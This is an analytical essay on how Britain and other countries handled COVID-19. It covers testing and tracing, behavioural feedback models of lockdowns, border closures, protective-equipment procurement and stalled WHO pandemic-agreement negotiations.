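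Many people could not afford to isolate. Statutory sick pay was £95.85 a week in 2020, and low-paid workers could not claim a £500 isolation payment until late September. Hallett concludes that insufficient financial and practical support made people less likely to comply. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) found that only 43% of people with symptoms reported isolating fully, whereas official surveys of people who had tested positive put the figure at about 80% or more. A confirmed result probably makes people more willing to stay at home, which is another reason to have enough tests.

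### What Test and Trace achieved for its cost

Hallett judges that the British system, once established, "was extremely effective". But according to UA.News' *Covid inquiry*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, she also finds that NHS Test and Trace, the English programme, came too late and cost too much, at more than £25 billion. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in October 2021 that the programme had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of transmission and letting people return to more normal lives. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK, a campaign group, says the system's failures led to deaths.

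In September 2020 the government's scientific advisers thought the programme was having only a marginal effect on transmission. In modelling published the following February, the programme estimated that testing, tracing and isolation had lowered Rt by 0.3 to 0.6 in October, but that estimate included the effect of people staying at home simply because they had symptoms.

Better evidence came from an accident between 25 September and 2 October 2020, when an outdated spreadsheet format cut off 15,841 positive results before they reached the national tracing system. The patients had received their results, but nobody traced their contacts until days later. Some areas lost many more cases than others for reasons unrelated to their outbreaks, which allowed Fetzer and Graeber to compare them in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021). They estimate that properly traced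 cases were associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks than cases that were initially missed.

So tracing seems to have worked well for the cases it reached, but too few infections entered the system in time for it to control the epidemic. This would explain how Hallett and the committee can both be largely right. It does not show whether the programme was worth the money. Most of the spending went on tests, which also protected hospitals and care homes and showed where the virus was spreading, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what would have happened without them. Some money was clearly wasted. The National Audit Office found that in mid-June 2020 call handlers were actively working for about 1% of their paid hours. Meanwhile, local health teams, who knew their areas, lacked data. De Souza (2026), writing on behalf of directors of public health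 across the UK in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, says poor access to real-time data made it very hard to monitor whether measures were working.

### How far the scaling premise holds

South Korea expanded testing to mass capacity in time, but the United States and Britain did not. All three had a working test by early February, so the science does not explain the difference. In the two slower countries, the first obstacles were a contaminated kit, an approval rule and officials who did not know what their own country's laboratories could do. Governments can remove such obstacles in days, whereas shortages of supplies and buildings take months to fix, even with almost unlimited money.

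How much testing a country needs also depends on when it starts. South Korea contained its first wave with roughly 15,000 tests a day. Britain had capacity for about 500,000 a day by the end of October 2020, but England still went into a second lockdown within a week. Hallett says that the early lack of testing made lockdowns more likely.

Defenders of resilience can point to this as a real success, but South Korea prepared after a frightening outbreak of its own, and Britain has since closed most of the large laboratories it built. Keeping them idle for a decade would have been expensive, so closing some was reasonable. South Korea's most important preparations were cheaper. It had an approval procedure written in advance and companies that officials could call on at once. Hallett's nine recommendations include plans for large-scale tracing, a nationwide digital tool and financial support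 for people who isolate. Britain could have made all of these preparations after SARS, except perhaps the digital tool.

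## Reacting late and acting early: behaviour, lockdowns and closed borders

Where testing and tracing could not contain the virus, people had to meet less. Populations outside China mostly did this on the scale needed, though in early 2020 many experts and well-informed amateurs had doubted that they would. This unexpected response is the best evidence in the pandemic record that societies can adapt.

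*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a 2020 essay on the online forum LessWrong about the pandemic and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), collects predictions made early in the pandemic. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a regular writer there, predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned against expecting much from governments that copied only a few features of China's policy. According to the essay, behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown well enough for it to work. Lockdowns then brought Rt, the average number of people each infected person infects, down to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe, and British compliance was higher than expected.

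The essay attributes this to people and governments planning badly for distant dangers but reacting strongly to near ones. It calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". The reaction works like a thermostat, because people stay at home when cases rise and go out again when cases fall, which pulls Rt towards 1. In the United States, where the federal government coordinated little, Rt hovered around 1 for months. Planning adds to this effect and can push Rt lower, as in Europe that spring or in Wuhan, where Rt reached 0.4.

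The pessimists misjudged the hospitalisation rate as well as behaviour. Early data suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need hospital treatment, but a later comment under the essay puts the British figure at about 2.3%. Dai was right in the end about how many people would catch the virus. The late reaction postponed infections more than it prevented them, and the toll was about a ninth of his lower estimate partly because many people caught the virus only after they had been able to get a vaccine.

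### A model of caution that follows deaths

Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2021), in *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19*, built the same idea into a standard epidemic model. In their version, people become more careful as daily deaths rise. Leaving out immunity, the rule amounts to

Rt = R0 × e^(−kD)

where D is the number of daily deaths and k is the strength of the caution that each death produces. When nobody is dying, Rt equals R0. As deaths rise, Rt falls, and deaths settle where Rt is 1, at

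D = ln(R0) / k

If D is daily deaths per million people and k is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, each additional daily death per million cuts transmission by about 18%. The last two columns of the table assume that nobody takes precautions and that each infection leads to the next after five days.

| R0 | Daily deaths per million where Rt = 1 | Cut in transmission needed | Doubling time | Growth in 14 days |
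|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 33% | 8.5 days | 3 times |
| 3 | 5.5 | 67% | 3.2 days | 22 times |
| 8 | 10.4 | 88% | 1.7 days | 340 times |

Deaths in this model can stabilise at a high level. At 5.5 daily deaths per million, a country of 60 million would have 330 deaths a day, or about 120,000 a year. If people tire of precautions and k halves, daily deaths settle at twice that level, a bigger increase than raising R0 from 3 to 8 would cause.

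The essay suggests that the response of 2020 would have worked perfectly against a virus with an R0 of 1.5 to 2 and would clearly have been inadequate at 8. In the model, deaths at an R0 of 8 settle at less than double the level for 3, but the formula lets people reduce their contacts without limit. If food supply, care and other essential work keep transmission at 15% of normal or more, reducing contacts cannot bring the reproduction number below 1.2 for a virus with an R0 of 8, and the epidemic keeps growing until enough people are immune.

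Delay is the other problem, because deaths reflect infections from weeks earlier. When cases double every three days, a 14-day delay multiplies them by about 25 (2^(14/3)). If people ignore the virus until daily deaths reach the settling level of 5.5 per million, and their response takes 14 days to affect deaths, deaths will reach almost 140 per million a day before they fall. Frightened people then cut their contacts by much more than they need to hold Rt at 1. Deaths drop, people become less cautious and a new wave begins. In 2020 people also reacted to news from Wuhan and Italy before many had died nearby, so the real overshoot was smaller.

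### How well the model fits

Atkeson and colleagues compared their model with daily deaths in 69 countries and 34 American states from March to November 2020. Deaths grew quickly at first, at rates that varied widely by region. Within 30 days of a region's 25th death, growth had slowed sharply almost everywhere, long before many people were immune. It then stayed in a fairly narrow band around zero, even during second and third waves. An epidemic model that left out changes in behaviour would have predicted a much higher peak.

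The match is less impressive than it looks, because a low average growth rate can still produce a large change in level. A country whose daily deaths rise tenfold over eight months has an average growth rate of only about 1% a day. Deaths that double every three days grow by about 26% a day, and in the data this rarely continued for long. People did stop the explosive phase, but they did not hold deaths at any particular level.

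The researchers found the same weakness when they estimated R0 and k from each region's first phase and applied them to later months. To reproduce the actual deaths, they had to multiply transmission by a correction factor, which they call a wedge. Italy, for example, had very few deaths in the summer of 2020, so the model predicts that people would relax and Rt would return to about 3. If Rt was really about 1, something else must have cut transmission by two-thirds. For Arizona, they had to raise transmission instead, because deaths there grew steadily for months when caution should have stopped the growth.

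These corrections were large and varied widely between places and over time. They could reflect lockdowns, masks, the seasons or flaws in the model. Pandemic fatigue, in the form of a lower k after the first phase, explained some of the differences between places, but only if transmission had also fallen for some other reason. *Four Stylized Facts about COVID‐19* (2024), a revised analysis by the same researchers, reported that growth rates had "fluctuated substantially" around zero and that differences between places remained large. These results support a control system less strongly than the narrow band in the earlier draft did.

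### Voluntary caution and legal orders

Acting late would do less harm if people would have stayed at home anyway. The American economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tested whether they would have by comparing visits to similar businesses in neighbouring counties, only some of which had ordered people to stay at home. NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* reports that visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions explained only 7, and that the fall began before the restrictions did. Lifting the orders also had little effect. Economic activity fell by 8% when governments imposed them and rose by 5% when they repealed them, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both economists worked.

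These results are strong evidence that most of the early caution was voluntary but, as Syverson himself points out, they do not show that the orders were useless. Without an order, visits would have fallen to 47% of their normal level, and with one they fell to 40%, so the orders removed about 15% of the remaining visits. If voluntary caution had brought Rt down to 1.1 and transmission was proportional to visits, the orders would have lowered Rt to 0.94, and cases would have halved in seven or eight weeks instead of doubling in five.

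Visits to shops are also an imperfect measure of transmission. The study did not cover manufacturing well, and it provides little evidence on meetings in private homes. An order in one county may also have made people next door more careful, in which case the comparison underestimates its effect. People who decide for themselves mostly consider their own risk, so a healthy 25-year-old has little selfish reason to avoid a party, even if a guest later infects a grandparent.

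Sweden relied on voluntary caution more than most of Europe. It limited gatherings and moved older pupils to remote teaching, but never ordered the population to stay at home. It avoided the explosive spread that some had predicted, and its excess deaths over the whole pandemic were among the lowest in Europe. But in 2020 its COVID-19 death rate was roughly ten times Norway's. Sweden's experience fits the feedback model, in which voluntary caution alone stops runaway growth but may leave deaths at a high level.

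Legal orders seem to have mattered more in the autumn, after people had lived with the virus for months. *EpiBeds* (2021), a model of the pressure on English hospitals, estimates that England's second lockdown in November 2020 brought Rt below 1 across the whole country. People may also have been reacting to rising deaths, so the lockdown may not have caused all of the fall in Rt.

### When a late reaction is enough

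A late reaction can help only if people see the danger and it grows slowly enough for them to change course. In 2020 people could follow cases and deaths almost daily, whereas nobody knows exactly where or when the 1918 influenza pandemic began. Even so, they reacted little in January and February, when the virus was already spreading undetected in Europe and the United States. Weeks passed between the first alarming reports and the worst days in hospitals, but many countries let most of that time go by before acting.

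For fear to change behaviour, people must also be able to protect themselves. One reader of the essay objected that isolation worked in 2020 because it was "a very selfishly effective intervention". Someone who stayed at home was safer whatever the neighbours did. Staying at home does not protect anyone from a failing power grid, and if a precaution protects only other people, fear will not lead many people to take it. The essay expresses doubt that dangers without precedent, such as AI systems that pursue goals of their own, would provoke the same reaction as disease, which people have feared throughout history.

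### Britain's lockdowns

The UK reacted late even though it was a rich country with good scientific advice. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* (2025), on political decisions in the UK's four nations, sums up the response as "too little, too late". All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. They did not speed up their response in February, partly because they had received misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

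On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to keep their distance and households with symptoms to quarantine. A week later it ordered everyone to stay at home. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, rejects the criticism that imposing this lockdown was wrong. She concludes that ministers had no alternative by then, but only because they had failed to act earlier. If they had introduced the milder measures sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. None of the UK's four governments had a strategy for ending it.

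According to the most widely quoted claim in the report's summary, modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March, a week earlier than it happened, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. After a complaint about this passage, the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, 2026). The regulator did not dispute Hallett's conclusions about timing, but criticised the summary for making a model's estimate sound certain and for describing the wrong scenario. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the figure in evidence, confirmed that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

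In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepts that "established" was too definitive and notes that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He says that the academic paper behind the figure did not make the scenario clear, and that Hallett based her finding on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses that the lockdown came a week late.

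The second criticism matters more for the question of adaptation. The model moved advice and compulsion together, so the figure of 23,000 deaths estimates the effect of delaying both by a week and doesn't isolate what legal force would have added. It is plausible as an estimate of the effect of delay. Acting a week earlier could in principle prevent 80% of infections if they double every three days, and the modelled reduction is well below that.

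The government's response in autumn 2020 is harder to excuse than its response in March. In March, ministers had poor data and had abandoned community testing, but by September they had good data, far more tests and months of warning about a second wave. Hallett finds that the measures England tried, such as limiting gatherings to six people, were unlikely to work. The government did not impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October. One in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and milder, and might conceivably have avoided it. Scottish ministers acted quickly against local outbreaks with strict measures. Cases in Scotland grew more gradually, and it did not need a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

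England's government had the information and the tools to act sooner, as a neighbouring government facing the same virus did. This is direct evidence against the premise of timely action. It also makes the thermostat less reassuring, because a government that waits for deaths to become alarming will react strongly, but always after the point when acting would have been least disruptive.

### New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan

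A few governments acted before many people had died. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020. Four days later, when it had about 100 known cases and no deaths, it announced a strict national lockdown. By June it had no known active cases. Australia also closed its border in March and put arriving travellers in hotel quarantine. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and later barred most foreigners. It went more than 250 days in 2020 without finding a locally acquired infection, and never imposed a national lockdown.

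By the end of 2021, COVID-19 had killed about 50 people in New Zealand, 850 in Taiwan and 2,200 in Australia. That is roughly 10, 36 and 86 deaths per million people, while Britain and the United States had each lost more than 2,000 per million. WHO's estimates of excess deaths show no overall rise in mortality in New Zealand or Australia across 2020 and 2021.

Life inside the closed borders was often more normal than in Europe. New Zealand's economy shrank by about a tenth in the second quarter of 2020, compared with about a fifth for Britain's, and recovered in the next quarter. But the restrictions were hard on some people. Melbourne spent 262 days under lockdown in 2020 and 2021. Australia stopped most of its citizens from leaving, and its limits on arrivals left tens of thousands of others stranded abroad. New Zealanders overseas had to compete for a small number of quarantine rooms,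 eventually through a kind of lottery. A royal commission later recommended changes to New Zealand's laws for the next pandemic.

It is uncertain how much of the difference in deaths was due to the strategy. All three places are islands with no land borders, and New Zealand and Australia met the virus in late summer, when respiratory infections spread less easily. New Zealand found its first case only on 28 February, so it could watch events in Italy before deciding. Taiwan had learned from SARS. All three have capable governments and could afford to support people unable to work. Japan, another island country, had low excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, although it did not aim for elimination and had no legal power to confine people to their homes.

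These advantages made elimination easier, but they do not explain the results on their own. When the virus got past quarantine in Melbourne in the winter of 2020, it spread quickly despite the city's geography and killed about 800 people. A lockdown brought local cases back to zero.

### China's elimination strategy and its end

China, a huge country with long land borders, also eliminated the virus for a time, though by harsher means. After the 76-day lockdown of Wuhan, it kept reported cases very low for nearly two years with border quarantine, mass testing and local lockdowns. The Omicron variant spread too fast for these measures to remain bearable. In the spring of 2022, the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. In late November, protests broke out in many places after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down western city. The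 government dropped most of its controls on 7 December.

Most of China's population caught the virus within weeks, in winter. The country had given billions of vaccine doses, but only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Outside estimates, which are based on limited data, mostly range from one to two million deaths.

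Even two million deaths would be about 1,400 per million people, less than half of Britain's rate by the middle of 2023. On deaths alone, China's strategy as a whole probably did better than Britain's, although China's younger population explains part of the gap. But many of the deaths in that final wave were avoidable, because the government had held the virus off for almost three years, two of them after vaccines existed, and had not used that time to protect the people most likely to die.

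Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan also had many deaths once they let the virus spread. COVID-19 killed about 10,000 people in Australia in 2022 and roughly 15,000 in Taiwan, which has a slightly smaller population and had vaccinated fewer of its oldest people. Counting excess deaths only to the end of 2021 therefore makes all three look more successful than they were. Their totals remained far below Britain's because most people were vaccinated before they were first exposed to the virus.

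### Britain's open borders

Britain is an island country too, but hardly used that advantage. In her Module 7 report, Hallett calls the decision not to introduce widespread border controls "a missed opportunity". In January and February 2020 the government asked, but did not require, travellers from Wuhan and some other high-risk areas to isolate. A coachload of tourists from Wuhan travelled through England, Scotland and Northern Ireland that February. LBC reports that about 6.8 million people arrived by air that month and 3.8 million in March. By April, 93% of countries and territories had border measures, but Britain added none until June.

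Hallett thinks that isolating all arrivals for 14 days could have had a significant effect, and that suspending flights from China in February could have given hospitals more time to prepare. According to UA.News, she identifies 18 February, when Britain had nine confirmed cases, as the best time to limit travel.

That date was probably too late to keep the virus out. Davis and colleagues estimate that it had been spreading inside Britain since about the end of January, so the nine confirmed cases were a small fraction of the real number. Stopping flights only from China would also have missed most of the infections that started Britain's first wave, which genetic studies later traced to Spain, France and Italy.

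Partial controls could still have bought some time, and a short calculation shows how much. If a country blocks a share s of infected arrivals before local spread begins, it delays its epidemic by

delay = T × log2(1 / (1 − s))

If infections double every three days, blocking half of infected arrivals delays an epidemic by three days, blocking 90% by ten, and blocking 99% by about 20. Border controls can delay it by months only if they stop nearly all infected travellers, or if the country also suppresses the outbreaks that get through. New Zealand did both. Border controls in February 2020 could realistically have delayed Britain's epidemic by one to three weeks, a substantial gain given that its lockdown came about a week late.

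### Prevention that buys time

Keeping a virus out of a country is prevention rather than adaptation, but it can support adaptation, so these cases do not simply count against a resilience-first strategy. A government may use prevention as a substitute for adaptation, hoping never to face the threat, or it may use it to delay the threat until its defences are ready. China's policy increasingly became a substitute. Australia, New Zealand and, less completely, Taiwan ended up using prevention as a delay, though in early 2020 none of them could know that a vaccine would arrive within a year.

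Atkeson (2021), in *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, finds that people's caution turns a short, very sharp epidemic into a long one. If no vaccine or effective treatment ever arrives, further public health measures do little to improve the final outcome, because most of the people they protect catch the virus later. If one is on the way, delaying infections long enough allows people to be vaccinated before they are exposed. Atkeson estimates that fast early measures combined with rapid vaccine development could have saved nearly 300,000 American lives, compared with the toll projected in early 2021.

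Delay is therefore valuable mainly when combined with a countermeasure. Australia applied this logic in 2021 by publishing a plan to relax its restrictions in stages, as 70% and then 80% of people aged 16 and over became fully vaccinated. China abandoned its controls without first announcing a vaccination threshold.

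## Coordination within and between governments

One organisation can rarely act early and have a working countermeasure on its own. A health ministry does not make masks, and a country that closes its border still buys medicines from abroad. Coordination between organisations that face the same threat can fail in three ways. They may fail to agree on a plan, even when all of them would accept any sensible one. They may agree but fail to pool resources such as stocks, laboratories, staff and data. Or each may gain by breaking the common plan, so somebody has to restrain them. This third problem is usually the hardest to solve, because an organisation that breaks the plan is acting sensibly from its own point of view.

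Agreement can be slow even when nobody objects. Hallett (2026) describes an example in *Module 5 Report*, her study of how Britain bought medical equipment. In June 2019 an expert committee recommended adding 20 million gowns to Britain's pandemic stockpile. The responsible board discussed this in October and began buying in February 2020. Until then the stockpile held no gowns, apart from a few in Northern Ireland. The health department's most senior official told Hallett that this speed was not unusual. Britain also failed to combine resources in spring 2020, when laboratories went unused. The clearest failures of restraint came in the market for protective equipment.

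### Rival buyers in the United States and Britain

On 16 March 2020 President Trump told American governors to try to get ventilators and other equipment themselves. States then bid against each other, against hospitals and against the federal emergency agency. Andrew Cuomo, New York's governor, said that rival offers had pushed the price of a ventilator from $25,000 to $45,000. Massachusetts lost about three million masks when, according to its governor, federal officials confiscated them at the port of New York. The state later borrowed a football team's plane to bring more masks from China.

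If factories can deliver 10 million masks this month and buyers want 30 million, bidding decides who gets the masks and at what price, but it can't produce the missing 20 million. High prices attract new producers over several months, so the competition had some use, but in the short run it favoured buyers with money and contacts over those with the most patients. Seven north-eastern states agreed to buy jointly in early May, after New York's first wave had peaked.

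Buyers within Britain even competed with each other. The health department set up one team to buy from factories in China and another to consider offers from other suppliers, mostly intermediaries. Hallett finds that the two teams sometimes competed directly, which raised prices. While officials in China waited for approval from London, they lost orders to other countries. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were responsible for their own purchases, and in the early months they were at a disadvantage because the UK government was placing larger orders with some of the same suppliers.

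### Stocks, offers and waste in Britain

Britain had a stockpile that should have given it time to organise its buying, but planners had designed it for 15 weeks of pandemic influenza, for use only in hospitals and only with patients who had symptoms. Much of it was too old to use. Officials expected only 1.3 million of the 3.8 million high-grade masks England held in January 2020 to be usable by April. Wales had none in date. England kept its stock in a single warehouse, which one health service director called "effectively a deep-freeze" because it took so long to get anything out.

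The backup was a set of contracts with suppliers who had promised to deliver quickly in an emergency. Officials checked every six months that the suppliers could do so. When officials activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, demand was surging worldwide and the suppliers could not deliver. Each supplier's promise may have been reasonable on its own, but a pandemic affects all of them at once, and far too many depended on China. There was no plan in case the contracts failed.

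Ministers then made an open appeal for protective equipment, although Cabinet Office officials had warned the health department on 23 March not to do so without a proper system for sorting the replies. About 15,000 suppliers made some 25,000 offers in 15 weeks, and each offer had to pass through eight steps, handled by eight separate groups of officials. On one day in May 2020, officials were assessing 6,063 offers and had another 2,400 waiting. They had rejected about 7,000 at the final stage, were negotiating over 371, and were awarding contracts for three.

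The government's defence, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021), was that a brand-new market called for brand-new suppliers. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that any increase in offers was worth having. This would be a good argument if sorting offers cost nothing, but a bad offer used up the time of officials who could have been completing a good one. Britain's search for ventilators suggests a better method. The prime minister first called a meeting of about 60 leading manufacturers and suppliers. Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, suspected that open appeals had added little compared with "getting the industry into a room". (The government made an open appeal for ventilators as well, and the replies swamped officials there too.)

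Ministers and officials also created a "High Priority Lane" for offers that seemed more credible, often because someone in government had passed them on. Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions to award contracts, but she found that suppliers with connections received favourable treatment. The lane also did not reliably identify good suppliers. The Herald reports that the National Audit Office found that more than half of the suppliers in it provided some stock unsuitable for front-line use.

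Britain's four governments wasted £9.9 billion of the £14.9 billion they spent on protective equipment, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. Some of the loss came from falling prices rather than useless goods. The health department reduced the value of its equipment by £8.7 billion in its 2020–21 accounts, including £4.7 billion because market prices had fallen since it bought. Overbuying was another cause. Most hospitals could not say how fast they were using gloves or gowns, so the government's advisers estimated demand and erred on the high side. Until May 2020 the buyers could not track when their earlier orders would arrive, and they kept ordering more.

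The four nations' spending gives some idea of how much organisation mattered. The last column shows the amounts in Hallett's report divided by her rounded population figures.

| Nation | Spending on protective equipment | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|
| England | £13.8 billion | £244 |
| Northern Ireland | £419 million | £233 |
| Wales | £385 million | £128 |
| Scotland | £446 million | £81 |

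Scotland and Wales each had one body that dealt directly with suppliers and bought and delivered nearly everything for the health service. England's equivalent bought through subcontractors and supplied only about half of the protective equipment that hospitals used. Hallett thinks the simpler systems adapted better, which fits the lower spending per person in Scotland and Wales. But Northern Ireland also had a simple system and spent almost as much per person as England, so organisation alone cannot explain the difference. The nations also shared equipment, which makes the comparison less exact.

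Hallett credits the improvised operation with eventually obtaining enough equipment. It had to deliver to about 58,000 places instead of 226 hospital trusts, because the original plan had left care homes and family doctors to find their own supplies. This partly supports the scaling premise, but the operation was expensive and came too late for many of the people who worked through the first wave.

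### Export bans and the limits of WHO's authority

Countries competed more harshly than American states did, because they could stop goods from leaving. Global Trade Alert, a monitoring project at the University of St Gallen, found that 54 governments had restricted exports of medical supplies by 21 March 2020. A month later, the World Trade Organization (WTO) counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of the pandemic. WTO rules generally forbid export bans but permit temporary ones to relieve critical shortages. Members are supposed to report such bans, but only 13 had.

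A ban on mask exports makes sense for the country that imposes it, since it keeps masks at home. When dozens of countries do the same, those without factories get nothing, and those with factories may lose the foreign fabric or components they need. Every government might prefer that there were no bans, but one that keeps exporting while others stop loses masks. When Italy asked its European partners for masks in late February 2020, no EU country sent any at first. In early March, Germany banned most exports of protective equipment and France requisitioned its masks.

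WHO could do little about this. The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, but in 2020 they did not cover trade in medical supplies. WHO can issue recommendations under them, but it cannot send inspectors without a government's consent or penalise a country that breaks the rules. When it declared the emergency in January 2020, it advised against restricting travel. Dozens of countries restricted it anyway, and many did not give WHO the reasons the Regulations require.

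WHO's weak authority was partly an advantage here. Australia barred most travellers from China on 1 February, against WHO's advice, and its early border controls helped keep deaths low. If WHO had been able to enforce its recommendations, it would have imposed a mistaken one. A strong central authority can make governments restrain themselves, but it also makes all of them follow its errors.

### Where coordination worked

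Scientists shared data far better than governments shared masks. By 2023, laboratories around the world had placed more than 15 million genomes of the virus in GISAID, a database set up in 2008 for influenza. Users must agree to credit the laboratory that supplied the data, so scientists benefit from sharing. Laboratories also keep the genomes they share, whereas a government that gives away masks has fewer left.

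Britain's chief medical officers urged hospitals to join a few national COVID-19 trials instead of starting their own. One of these, RECOVERY, enrolled more than 11,000 patients at some 175 hospitals in about three months from March 2020, with every hospital following the same simple instructions. In June it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Many hospitals elsewhere ran small separate trials that recruited too few patients to show whether a treatment worked.

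The European Union reduced export restrictions between its members, though partly at the expense of other countries. On 15 March 2020 the European Commission required a licence for exports of protective equipment to countries outside the EU. Germany and France then relaxed their restrictions on sales to other members. The Commission could impose the licence requirement because EU countries had given it control of their external trade policy decades earlier. Its first call for offers for a joint purchase of protective equipment attracted no suitable ones and had to be repeated. Britain was still eligible to take part but missed the early rounds, which the government blamed on a communication problem. Joint purchasing worked better for vaccines. The Commission negotiated for all 27 members and offered each a share in proportion to its population, so small countries did not have to outbid large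 ones.

In all these cases, either the participants gave up little by sharing or an institution with the necessary authority already existed, so nobody had to create one during the emergency.

### What governments have repaired internationally

In June 2024, WHO's members agreed the first reform, a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and asked countries to cooperate on funding and access to medical products. They came into force for most countries in September 2025, but they do not give WHO the power to inspect or punish countries.

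The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it has not yet taken effect. Governments postponed the hardest question, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to an annex. This would require countries to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, in return for access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that others develop from them. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. After that, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect.

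The bargain addresses rich countries' failure to leave enough vaccine for others. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 influenza, arguing that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. A separate deal for influenza followed in 2011. In the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, so COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses, had to wait. Under the new agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of what they produce in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

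Richer and poorer countries each want the other side to commit first. Richer countries want researchers to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously, according to *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, a Hindustan Times report on the July 2026 round of talks. Poorer countries fear that nobody could then hold a company to its side of the bargain. A sequence is useful to everyone as soon as it is public, so a country that shares it without a contract has nothing left to bargain with. But waiting for lawyers to check contracts would delay the first tests and vaccines. Both concerns are reasonable, which helps explain why the talks have taken so long.

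Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. After the September round they still had not agreed which pathogens the system should cover, and some delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes (Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), published by the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries). When the ninth round opened on 2 November, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo, WHO's director-general urged negotiators to finish the work (Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026)). The round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text. Three more sessions will follow from January to March, and the new target is the assembly of May 2027 (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)), more than seven years after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.

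WHO has lost the United States, usually its largest funder. The American withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, and the United States also rejected the 2024 amendments, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. American companies, including Pfizer and Moderna, could still sign supply contracts with WHO, but the United States has no obligation to support the system. On this evidence, governments have better formal arrangements for coordination than in 2020, but probably coordinate less effectively.

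### Britain's 2026 strategy and Exercise Pegasus

Britain has done more at home. The health department published a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026, and the government also plans a pandemic bill. According to Hallett, the strategy prepares for several kinds of disease instead of one and includes supplies for adult social care. It also adopts "dynamic" stockpiling, in which hospitals use older stock in their everyday work and warehouses replace it, so less expires. These changes correct faults that the pandemic exposed, but some may not be in place until 2030. Hallett asks for more urgency and wants at least three months' supply of protective equipment for the whole health and care system by July 2027.

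Between September and November 2025 the government also ran Exercise Pegasus, a rehearsal for a new pandemic that involved all four nations. It was Britain's first pandemic exercise on that scale since Exercise Cygnus in 2016. Exercises are useful only if they test the right things and someone acts on the results, and Britain's record on both is poor. The report on Cygnus described arrangements for buying critical care equipment such as ventilators as "robust". Another exercise in 2016, based on MERS, led to a recommendation for a paper on how South Korea had handled that disease, but officials never completed it. Hallett found that no British exercise before COVID-19 had rehearsed mass testing. She wants future exercises to test emergency buying and distribution as well.

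### Many bodies or few

Critics of a resilience-first strategy can draw a general argument from all this. Resilience depends on many bodies doing their parts, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, while a restriction may need only one government and a few companies. A simple calculation shows how serious the problem can be. If a response needs n organisations to succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, then

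chance that all succeed = p^n

With ten organisations that are each 90% reliable, the chance is only 35%. Defenders of resilience reply that organisations can also act as backups for each other. If any one of them is enough, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten organisations that are each only 30% reliable then succeed 97% of the time.

During the pandemic, some organisations acted as backups when others failed, while others were links in a chain, where any one of them could stop the whole process. When official Chinese laboratories held back the virus's genome, one team in Shanghai published it. When the company that supplied England's hospitals could not cope, the procurement bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland expanded their work without their governments having to step in. But an English hospital got its masks only if officials approved the offer, the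 factory delivered, an inspector passed the goods and a warehouse sent them on. It is therefore useful to ask which parts of a resilience plan are backups and which are links in a chain.

Backups also have to be independent of one another, and often they were not. All four UK nations had expired stock because they relied on the same slow system to replace it. Suppliers with separate contracts depended on the same Chinese factories. Having many organisations gives little protection if they share a supplier or a mistaken assumption.

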